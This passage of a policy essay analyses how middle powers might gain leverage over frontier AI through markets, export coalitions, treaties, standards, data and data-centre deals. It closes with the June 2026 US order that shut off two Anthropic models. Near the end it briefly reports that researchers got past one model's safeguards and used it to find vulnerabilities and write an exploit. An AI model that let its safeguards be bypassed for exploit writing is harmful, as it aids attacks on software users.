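The second mechanism is a shift in how a developer gets value from its models, from sales toward internal use. A company can use its best model to write code and run experiments for the next one, which requires no customers. If the EU supplies a fraction e of a developer's revenue and internal use provides a fraction v of its models' total value, the EU market accounts for e × (1 − v) of that value. With e at one sixth, the EU's share is 17 percent when all the value comes from sales, 8 percent when half comes from internal use, and under 2 percent when nine tenths does.

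Nobody knows how large v is, but it is probably rising. Rijo reports that on 2 November Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Eight days later the company said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

The AI Act also has less force over models that a company never sells. Its duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market. According to the Act's preamble, they should not cover a model used only for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore keep its most capable model for internal use and sell Europe an older one, and the EU would lose influence over the model that might matter most for safety.

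For now, developers cannot limit their models to internal use, because they fund their compute with sales and with money from investors who expect future sales. Market access should therefore remain a source of some leverage as long as a company has to raise money from outside. A developer that the American government funded for military reasons, or one with huge profits from a few domestic customers, would depend less on the European market.

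### What developers have changed for Europe

Developers have changed their behaviour for European regulators several times, but mostly only within Europe. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI had added clearer privacy notices, an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. The same week, OpenAI let users everywhere keep new conversations out of training by switching off their chat history. That looks like a small Brussels effect, though OpenAI may have planned the change anyway.

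In August 2024, after Ireland's data regulator took it to court, the social network X agreed to stop using some European users' posts to train its Grok model. This affected Grok's development only by removing some of the training data. In September 2024, Meta released models that could interpret images, but the licence gave companies and individuals based in the EU no right to use them. Meta had blamed this decision on European regulation, which it called unpredictable. Because developers can keep a product out of Europe, a strict rule may deprive Europeans of access without changing the model that everyone else uses.

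OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to assess their models' most serious risks and report to the AI Office, but Meta refused to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, well before the Code, so it is hard to say how much of their testing Europe caused. Leicht doubts that the EU's transparency rules add much to those in California's frontier-model law, which binds the same companies at home. The Code still gives a foreign regulator regular information that it would otherwise have to ask companies to share voluntarily. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic has also offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, a model it otherwise offers only to selected users.

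No developer in these cases slowed down or gave up a capability. The changes to data handling, disclosure and release dates cost little compared with the value of the European market, as expected from the comparison between fines and revenue.

### Regulation in other middle powers

Other governments have followed the EU much more in what they regulate than in making their rules binding. Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions are in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

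Binding AI rules usually apply to the businesses that deploy or buy AI rather than those that develop it, often because an existing regulator already supervised them. Prohibitions cover uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as capabilities, so enforcement has to wait until someone misuses a system. Many governments have set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none of those bodies can act on their findings.

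South Korea is among the few middle powers with a binding general AI law. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of systems trained with very large amounts of compute. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines.

Schwab and colleagues think this record leaves the question open. Earlier surveys counted laws without recording whom they bound, so in their view nobody could yet test the claim that middle-power regulation has failed. Their results partly support Leicht, since few governments outside the EU have tried to bind developers. But they also mean that middle powers have not used most of their leverage from market access. If the EU supplies half of Anthropic's foreign revenue, the other half comes from countries that have so far placed almost no binding conditions on how developers build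 their models. Adding those markets would double the sales at stake, but only if the governments acted together.

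## Coalitions, treaties and standards votes

Two suppliers of the same input can do more harm together than the sum of what each could do alone. Suppose two countries each provide 45 percent of a target's imports of some good, and buyers can switch fairly easily (σ = 6 in the formula that Clayton and colleagues use). If one country stops selling, the target's import price rises by 13 percent. If both stop, only a tenth of the original supply remains, and the price rises by 58 percent.

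If American developers' compute would otherwise have tripled, a one-year ban on high-bandwidth memory exports by South Korea alone would leave them with 53 percent less than planned. Micron would still supply them, but if Japan and Taiwan, where it has made most of its high-bandwidth memory, joined the ban, the shortfall would approach 67 percent.

Countries that supply different inputs help each other by blocking replacements. If Taiwan cut off chips to the United States, a Dutch ban on sales of chipmaking machines would hardly reduce American chip supply further in the first year. But it would hold back new plants in Arizona, so the Taiwanese cut-off would hurt for longer.

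If other foreign markets joined an EU ban, Anthropic might stand to lose twice as much in sales, and it would have fewer customers for the computing capacity it freed. Retaliating against a group also costs more. American tariffs on Dutch goods alone would barely affect American shoppers, but tariffs on the EU, Japan and South Korea at once would affect them noticeably. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 lets it respond with trade restrictions when a foreign government puts pressure on one member. No such law ties the EU to Japan, South Korea or Taiwan.

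### The reward for leaving first

The target of a joint cut-off can defeat it by getting just one supplier of each withheld input to start selling again. It can privately offer that supplier what the group was publicly demanding. The first supplier to leave can demand a lot in return, but once it resumes sales, the others have little leverage left and the target has no reason to offer them concessions.

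A member that weighs gains against losses will stay if

Δ × B + F > R + S

A member stays in a coalition only if BΔ + F > R + S. B is what the member gains if the coalition succeeds, and Δ is how much its membership raises the chance of success. F is the penalty its partners would impose if it left, R is the retaliation it suffers if it stays, and S is the reward the target offers it for leaving. In an invented example where B is 50, R and S are 10 each, and F is zero, the member stays only if its membership raises the chance of success by more than 40 percentage points. Taiwan's membership may matter that much in a chip cut-off, but Portugal's does not, and its government could reasonably think that the coalition would succeed or fail whether or not Portugal belonged.

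A coalition seeking a slowdown in AI development faces a different problem from one seeking access to models. A slowdown would benefit every country, including those that left the coalition early, so each is tempted to let the others bear the burden. Washington can grant access one country at a time, so a coalition that won access could exclude deserters. But Washington could also win over the one member whose machines it needs by promising it the same models on the same terms as American users.

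Bremmer (2026), founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, sees this happening across the developing world. He warns that once the United States and China have locked in bilateral deals on infrastructure, digital systems and security, other countries will find it much harder to check their dominance.

### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, of the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, have written the most explicit plan for a middle-power coalition. The plan aims to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking. They call the usual alternative the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes the winner will respect its sovereignty.

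Members would accept limits on AI research and a system for verifying them, then use trade to press other countries to join. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. Until then, no member would have to confront a superpower that the group was too small to influence.

The population condition is much harder to meet than the GDP condition. By rough 2025 figures, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Taiwan together have about 30 percent of world GDP but less than 10 percent of the population. The EU and India alone would meet both conditions. They would have a large market and the Dutch lithography machines, but no control over Taiwan's chips or South Korea's memory, so their coalition could take effect and still be too weak to deny anyone compute quickly.

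Once active, the coalition would ban exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. Precedents include the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the import restrictions, members would lose some or all of their access to American models, giving up a share of AI's benefits in return for influence over its development.

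The penalties would escalate as a country pursued more dangerous research outside the system, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. The agreement would set the penalty for each breach in advance, and all members would act at once, so that a superpower could predict the response and could not easily single out one member for retaliation. In extreme cases, members could treat such research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

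Amadori and colleagues expect each new member to make staying outside the coalition more damaging, until each superpower could badly harm the other by joining first. But they think this pressure may fail once superpowers believe that superintelligence is within reach. Superpowers may then accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and even complete economic isolation may not be enough to make them concede. In the terms used earlier, the cost of conceding (C) may rise until no trade loss (L) can exceed it.

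### The case against it, and the reply

Leicht praises the plan for being honest about what it would take to influence AI development, but thinks it shows that the aim is unrealistic. Leicht calls it an all-in strategy with "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". A government that joined could not easily withdraw if the penalties failed, and the members would be too politically different to hold together. Leicht also expects the proposal to offend Washington, which would see it as foreigners trying to regulate American industry without American voters' consent.

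A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a related objection, that the plan assumes members will share the burden of retaliation, but Washington can press them one at a time and make early defection attractive. Amadori called this a good point that the first version had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. Amadori argued that the coalition ultimately depends on deep conviction, because it would be hard to tempt a government that expected superintelligence to lead, at best, to the United States dismantling its state.

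Both answers fit the inequality above, since penalties raise F and conviction raises B. The penalties look weak, because the remaining members would have to enforce them against a country that Washington was rewarding. Amadori is right that a sufficiently frightened government would not defect. But visible progress toward superintelligence, the evidence most likely to frighten middle powers, would also persuade the superpowers that they were close enough to it to justify the losses.

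An accident could break this link, because it could alarm every government without making victory look nearer. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) concludes that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. A coalition that already had an agreed text might then be able to act within weeks, so there is good reason to draft one even if no government would sign it today.

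### A treaty that starts with Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the risk of losing control of AI. The agreement would start with the United States and China, the first members of its Executive Council. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold for a frontier model, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

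Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore need middle powers to join, but expect to bring them in by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions if necessary. Middle powers would have little say over the terms. The council could later admit states with particular leverage over AI development, which might give the Netherlands or Taiwan a seat. The inspectors would also depend on the concentrated chip supply chain to track new chips.

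MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a procedure for orderly withdrawal, which may make joining easier. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist yet, and that new methods of developing AI could make the limits less effective.

Whether the two superpowers would want such a deal depends on what each expects to gain by racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models their choice with game theory, varying each side's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about the outcome. In the model, a moratorium is in each side's own interest under some conditions. The room for a moratorium currently looks limited, though there are signs of change.

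Middle powers could be more useful enforcing a treaty than starting one. Suppose the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea promised to stop supplying whichever superpower broke a moratorium. This threat would be far more credible than a cut-off aimed at Washington alone, because the other superpower would support the suppliers and could share the cost. For the same reason, it would work only after both superpowers had signed.

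A treaty can also fail to take hold after states sign it. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University, which keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements, notes that 25 of the 143 signatories of the Arms Trade Treaty have yet to ratify it. The centre concludes that whether an agreement takes hold depends on domestic politics, particularly on whether anyone at home will pay to keep it.

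### The coalitions that exist

So far, the United States and China have built the AI coalitions to which most middle powers belong. According to the Hudson Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, representatives of Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the United Kingdom signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica with the American official Jacob Helberg on 12 December 2025. Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined within weeks, and the EU joined in June 2026. The coalition had 24 members later that month (*PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, 2026) and still had 24 in September.

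Pax Silica has many of the members that a chip coalition would need, but it instead encourages them to adopt export controls and joint projects that reduce their reliance on China. In June, 35 countries endorsed an American statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that they committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The commitment is not binding, but the US government will probably quote it if a European regulator later wants to hold back an American model. The EU and India, which could meet the conditions of Amadori and colleagues' treaty by themselves, have both joined Pax Silica.

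Membership has brought no published right to American models. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, but at the June summit the State Department defended its limits on Anthropic's models (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). In November the United States, India and eight other members signed a further declaration on protecting AI supply chains (news agency report in Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). It sets up five working groups and, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), imposes no trade restrictions for now.

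The forum would be a natural place for its members to jointly request guaranteed access, but they have not done so publicly. Washington needs its allies' help to enforce chip controls against China, and it could grant such a request without giving up its lead. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe, despite having ASML, bargains from weakness because it has no coherent industrial policy for chips.

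China launched its own body seven months after Pax Silica. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Indonesia is also a founding member. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the organisation aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch. The stated aims do not limit what Chinese developers may build, so members are more likely to gain Chinese technology than influence over it.

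A country that could join both groups might play one against the other, and Washington has prepared to stop this. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report from August, describes a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that endorsed the June statement. In it, American officials warn that membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when or in what form Washington would send it. If Washington enforced such a rule, middle powers in Pax Silica would lose much of their ability to bargain by threatening to turn to China before any supply chain could change.

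### Coordination without a superpower

The best-known call for a middle-power coalition is the speech that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, gave at Davos in January 2026. He proposed "variable geometry", in which different groups of countries cooperate on different issues. Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, argues that such a coalition can succeed only if the EU and its members play a major part. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) argues that the gap between the speech and actual coordination began to show in February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran without consulting NATO allies.

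Canada has since concentrated on its own capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes a policy of Canadian-controlled computing, laws against specific harms, and single-issue coalitions. The government has committed C$2 billion to computing, while Meta plans to spend C$13 billion on one data centre in Alberta. Pooling resources with other middle powers would narrow such gaps only a little. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to that. This limits any plan to build a frontier model together.

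In October, Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, supported a call by Canadian foreign-policy experts for Canada and the EU to outline a Middle Power Charter at their Montreal summit, and wanted the charter to cover technology and AI. The same month, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help advance cooperation, which other middle powers increasingly see as necessary. Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States, and Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks it could use the post to seek global rules against losing control of AI. He adds that Britain needs the United States and China on board, so even an advocate of British leadership does not expect middle powers to restrain AI development by themselves.

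Cybersecurity may be an easier place to begin, because countries that share warnings about attacks benefit at once and give Washington no reason to retaliate. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers do better when they work together than when they act alone. Cooperation would improve their defences, but it would not give them anything to withhold.

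### Who votes on standards

In the international bodies that write technical standards, as in the UN General Assembly, a middle power has the same formal vote as a superpower. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. Each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body, such as Germany's DIN. A draft normally passes if at least two-thirds of active members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The United States cannot pass a standard alone, and a modest group of European and Asian countries can block one. Companies have no vote, but their employees write much of the text as experts whom the national bodies appoint.

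The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards that support EU laws. Their members are the national bodies of 34 countries, and formal votes take account of population as well as the number of countries in favour. Since 2023, only bodies from the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area have taken the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. British experts can still help with the drafting, but Britain has no decisive vote. These votes matter more than most because a company that follows the finished standard is legally presumed to comply with the law.

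An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. SC 42 began work in 2018 on a standard that defines basic AI terms, and ISO and IEC published it in July 2022. ChatGPT appeared four months later, and the committee then started an amendment to cover generative AI. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023 for standards on high-risk uses of AI, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it, and the delay was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the rules for those uses.

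Developers can set standards much faster than ISO. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to outside software and data. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support in April. Within about five months, the three leading American developers had settled on a shared standard without any country voting. If a government had proposed a standard to ISO on the day Anthropic published the protocol, it would be due around November 2027.

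By the time a committee votes, companies in every member country may have built products around the developers' format, leaving delegates little reason to support an incompatible one. A middle power's vote therefore has the most influence before companies settle on a practice, which in AI may take only months. After that, a vote keeps more of its influence where a government can write the standard into law.

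Governments can also get involved earlier, by helping to create the practice. Schwab and colleagues describe a view that the most realistic path to global coordination is "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared tests and market expectations that work like regulation. Britain's AI Security Institute, which already tests leading models, is better placed to influence that process than a delegate voting on the result three years later. But developers give the institute access voluntarily and could withdraw it if the tests became too burdensome.

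## Data, data-centre sites and investment

A middle power's vote on a standard loses its value once developers have settled on a practice, but its other assets may become more valuable because developers are running short of them. The most promising are data from factories and other physical work, and sites where a developer can switch on chips quickly. Money was also a valuable asset until recently, but the leading developers can now raise it almost anywhere.

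### Why general text has lost its value

Developers trained the first large language models mostly on books and the open web. Owners of that text had leverage until developers copied it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, over about half a million books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement didn't require Anthropic to withdraw any model. Developers still want new text and images to keep models current, but losing one country's newspapers would hardly slow them.

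Developers also depend less on human writing than they used to. They use existing models to produce new training examples, called synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best when a computer can easily check the result, as with a mathematical proof or code that has to pass tests, and no government can withhold that kind of feedback.

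A computer can't tell by itself whether a weld will hold or a patient will recover, so someone has to make the weld or treat the patient and record what happened. Many of these records come from factories, hospitals and power grids in middle powers, and most have never been on the open web. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a research and careers organisation, Leicht said that American developers want close ties with older industries, partly for their data.

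### Factory, robot, health and grid data

Japan has the most ambitious project for using such data. Noetra, a venture with 44 corporate and other investors, is developing models for robots, factories, transport and energy systems. Brookings considers the data from Japanese factory floors a strategic asset that others cannot easily copy. But Noetra plans to train on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules. For comparison, *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips of an earlier generation in December 2025.

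Japan has data that American developers lack, and it needs American chips, so the two could trade. How Japan shares the data would affect how long its leverage lasts. A manufacturer that sells a copy of its data has little left to bargain with. Brookings recommends federated training, in which a shared model learns inside each plant and the raw data never leave, so that competing firms can cooperate. This method also helps in bargaining, because the developer needs access again for each new round of training. A threat to refuse access would work slowly, though, because the model keeps what it has already learned and only later versions suffer.

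Japan would also need partners to make such a threat. China accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, 4.5 times as many as Japan. American developers are unlikely to get much data from Chinese plants, but the remaining robots are spread across Japan, South Korea, Germany, the United States and other countries. If Japan refused to share data, a developer could seek it from a German carmaker.

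Because of China's lead, Brookings advises middle powers not to compete on price. It recommends that they focus on hospitals, power grids, water systems, railways and ports, where regulators might reject a Chinese controller at any price. Governments would commit to buying each other's systems, giving suppliers their first customers and a steady flow of operating data.

The table compares four kinds of data. The last two columns are judgements.

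| Data | What a developer lacks | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory processes | Unpublished records of faults and how engineers fixed them | Data from customers that run American systems |
| Robot movements | Practice with real objects | Developers' own robots, and better simulation |
| Health records | Outcomes years after treatment | Records from large American hospital groups |
| Power grids | Records of rare faults and overloads | Records from American grid operators |

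Robot data will probably lose its value first. In a hypothetical case, a developer running 10,000 of its own robots for 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, would collect 60 million hours of practice annually. Japan's roughly 450,000 industrial robots work far more hours, but many repeat the same movement all day. Process data should keep its value longer, because a developer would need its own steel mill, for example, to produce the same kind of records. The developer could still get that data by selling a mill an AI system under a contract that lets the developer learn from the system's use. A government that wants to keep this leverage would have to watch those contracts as closely as any data sale.

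Industrial data could help a country get access to models or a share of the income from industrial AI, but it gives the country little influence over how fast general models improve, because developers can train general models without that data.

### Trading sites for access

Leicht's preferred bargain is "compute-for-access". A middle power lets a developer build data centres quickly, and in return the developer guarantees **access parity**, meaning the country's users get the same models on the same terms as users in the United States. The guarantee matters because Leicht expects security and economic constraints to limit access to frontier AI.

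The promise would cost a developer little, but delays to a site are expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay in the United States would cut that value by $543 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little difference.

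Leicht gives 18 to 24 months as the benchmark for a large site, and thinks a country that could offer about a gigawatt in one to two years could probably get access parity in return. The table shows Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates of the time from a site's approval to its first running chips. The last column applies their estimates of how delay affects the gap with the United States, interpolating where necessary.

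| Country | Months to first operation | Behind the United States | Value lost per 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 2 months ahead | None |
| United States | 24 | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 10 months | About $480 million |
| South Korea | 40 | 16 months | About $770 million |
| Germany | 42 | 18 months | About $880 million |

Of the four middle powers in the table, only the Emirates meets Leicht's benchmark. The true gap is probably wider, because these estimates exclude the time projects spend getting their main permits, which can take years in Europe. The wait for a grid connection alone can reach seven years in Germany and ten in the Netherlands. Developers can shorten the wait by a year or more by generating power on site with gas turbines, but manufacturers now take two to three years to deliver large ones. Britain hopes that its AI Growth Zones, areas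 with faster planning approval, will bring grid connections forward by up to five years.

The ranking could change quickly. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth among the ten countries in the model, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. Polls show that data centres are unpopular in the United States, and legislators in several states have proposed bills to block new ones. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and in the model a prolonged war would drop the Emirates to sixth place.

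Smaller countries may also find buyers for data-centre sites. Santos (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI pursue smaller AI data center deals*, reports that the two companies want sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because these are available sooner. A gigawatt would take about 40 such sites, so each host would have much less to bargain with.

### What the deals have obtained

In mid-2026 Leicht said that access guarantees were "not yet part of any of the deal frameworks". None of the agreements made public since then appears to contain one.

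The Emirates' Stargate deal gave the country access to advanced models, but the company providing them hasn't promised to maintain that access. Leicht thinks the country couldn't have asked for much more, because persuading Washington to export the chips was already difficult.

The deal for Stargate Norway, OpenAI's planned site in the country, came before governments were worried about being cut off from frontier AI. OpenAI partly withdrew, and Microsoft took over the building. *Anthropic's Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway* (Ticong, 2026) describes a later six-year agreement for computing at a former Bitcoin-mining site in Tydal. The seller, Volta, is a private company and has no reason to give up income to guarantee Norwegian hospitals access to a model.

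Britain tried to bargain with Washington as well as with the developers. Its Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States included data centres, but in December 2025 American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI then pulled back from its planned British site, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that the deal was heading in the right direction before it stalled, and that most Stargate agreements are too limited to supply a whole economy.

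Australia may have the best chance of getting a guarantee of continued access to models. Anthropic was interested in up to 5 gigawatts of capacity in New South Wales, three times the size of Australia's entire data-centre infrastructure, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney. In a 2026 agreement, Anthropic promised to share safety findings and data on how people use AI, and it announced A$3 million in research partnerships. It also agreed to follow the government's expectations for data centres in any future Australian operations, according to ministers Ayres and Charlton in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*. Singapore's October agreement with Anthropic covers safety and model evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). These terms give governments more information about the models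 but do not oblige Anthropic to keep supplying the models.

Two Australian proposals would go further. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* recommends allowing American companies to build data centres only if Australia gets access to inference. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* proposes that builders reserve part of their capacity for the country. If Washington cut off access to a model, Australians could still use the reserved computers to run an open-weight model, though probably a weaker one.

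### Whether a guarantee would hold

Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with the American government, which can reopen an agreement over an unrelated dispute. A developer with contracts and data centres abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington for an exemption. The interviewer objected that developers might be powerless in the crises that matter most. Leicht replied that the American order in June 2026, which temporarily shut down two Anthropic models, did not breach access parity, because Americans lost access too.

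That reply is weak. According to Brookings, the order barred only foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. If developers learn to do that, a similar order would leave Americans with access and cut off everyone else, which parity is meant to prevent. Leicht's stronger point is that a company with a large foreign site would at least argue against such an order.

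A host government could instead threaten to switch off the site. In *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), Leicht suggested that a country would need roughly 5 percent of the world's compute to have leverage like that of a major oil exporter. The Emirates might reach 5 to 10 percent in the best case, while the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's projects together would reach about 2 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more optimistic and think a single-digit share would be enough to do real harm if the host could credibly take it offline.

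Growth would soon make up for the loss. If American developers lost 5 percent of their compute, they would return to the original level in about 17 days with the rest tripling each year, or about 46 days with it growing by half each year. But users would notice at once, because nobody can stockpile a model's answers, and the effect on a single company could be much worse. A developer with a third of its compute in one country would need more than four months to recover even if it were tripling its capacity each year. A host therefore has leverage mostly over the companies that depend on it, and little over the United States.

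Seizing or closing a site would also harm the host, because chips need replacing every three to six years and the government would then have trouble importing more. A government has a better chance of getting a guarantee before it approves a site, when it can offer faster approval and the developer can still build elsewhere.

Faster American construction would end this leverage. In the Carnegie model, American projects would overtake the Emirates if they finished nine months sooner. Allied companies are already helping the United States add capacity. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, describes a $45 billion deal in which the British company Nscale will supply Anthropic with 460 megawatts from a site in West Virginia that does not need the grid. The leverage would also weaken if chips became scarcer than power, since developers would then have more sites than they could fill with chips.

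### Buying shares in exchange for access

Forethought proposes that middle powers invest "billions or trillions" in the leading AI companies once they list on the stock market, in return for access guarantees. When Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, it sold about $81 billion of shares and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. At that price, one percent of the company costs $17.5 billion. The €10 billion that the EU and its members have offered for up to seven gigafactories would buy about two-thirds of one percent.

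The price of a one percent stake in Anthropic had risen almost tenfold in little over a year. The company's September 2025 funding round valued it at $183 billion, so one percent then cost less than $2 billion. State funds from Singapore and Qatar took part in that round, but there is no public sign that either country got guaranteed access to models.

Forethought's timing is also a problem. When a government buys shares on the stock market, the money goes to the previous owner, so the company has no reason to offer anything in return. The company can also raise the same capital from investors who don't ask for guaranteed access. A larger stake might bring votes, but Washington can review and block foreign purchases that come with a board seat or access to technical secrets. A shareholder also couldn't protect itself against an order from the American government.

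A state that lends to a developer or builds for it has a more direct relationship with the company. GIC, a Singaporean state fund, and the Australian firm Macquarie are paying for new American data centres that Anthropic will rent, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*. An investor could ask for access terms in such a lease. But this money helps build American sites, which reduces the leverage of countries that offer their own.

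Shares in AI companies still make sense as a hedge, even without guaranteed access to frontier AI. If AI moves income from workers to a few companies, a country that hosts none of them may lose tax revenue, and dividends or rising share prices could replace some of it.

Investment could give governments leverage again if capital became scarce. Anthropic has to meet roughly $450 billion of its computing and infrastructure commitments before 2031, more than five times what the listing raised. If its sales fell short and private investors lost confidence, a government could buy new shares directly from the company and write access terms into the same contract. Anthropic will have no need for such a deal if its revenue covers the commitments.

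## Dependence on American and Chinese models

If a middle power secures access to American models, Washington could later withdraw it. The middle power's leverage is what it can gain by withholding chips or machines, minus what it would lose through retaliation, and access to AI models could become the largest part of that loss.

In a hypothetical example, a government could win a concession worth 1 percent of GDP a year but would lose 0.5 percent to tariffs and other retaliation. It would break even if being cut off from AI models cost another 0.5 percent. If AI adds a share a to GDP and substitutes would preserve a fraction h of that gain, a cut-off costs a × (1 − h). The table shows when this cost reaches 0.5 percent.

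| Share of AI's benefit that substitutes preserve (h) | AI's contribution to output when the lever stops paying | Time until then, if the contribution starts at 0.5% and doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | None |
| 50% | 1% | 1 year |
| 80% | 2.5% | 2.3 years |
| 95% | 10% | 4.3 years |

Good substitutes would keep the lever usable for years longer. The example assumes users switch instantly, so it understates the damage in the first weeks.

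### The cut-off of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a preview of Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company considered it too dangerous for general release. On 2 June it added 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The countries include India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Free Press Journal. The same day, the White House issued an executive order that set up voluntary previews of the strongest models for the government before anyone else.

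On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for cyberdefence.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two of its models, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

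The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. According to Anthropic, weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. Tech Policy Press notes a single-source report that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

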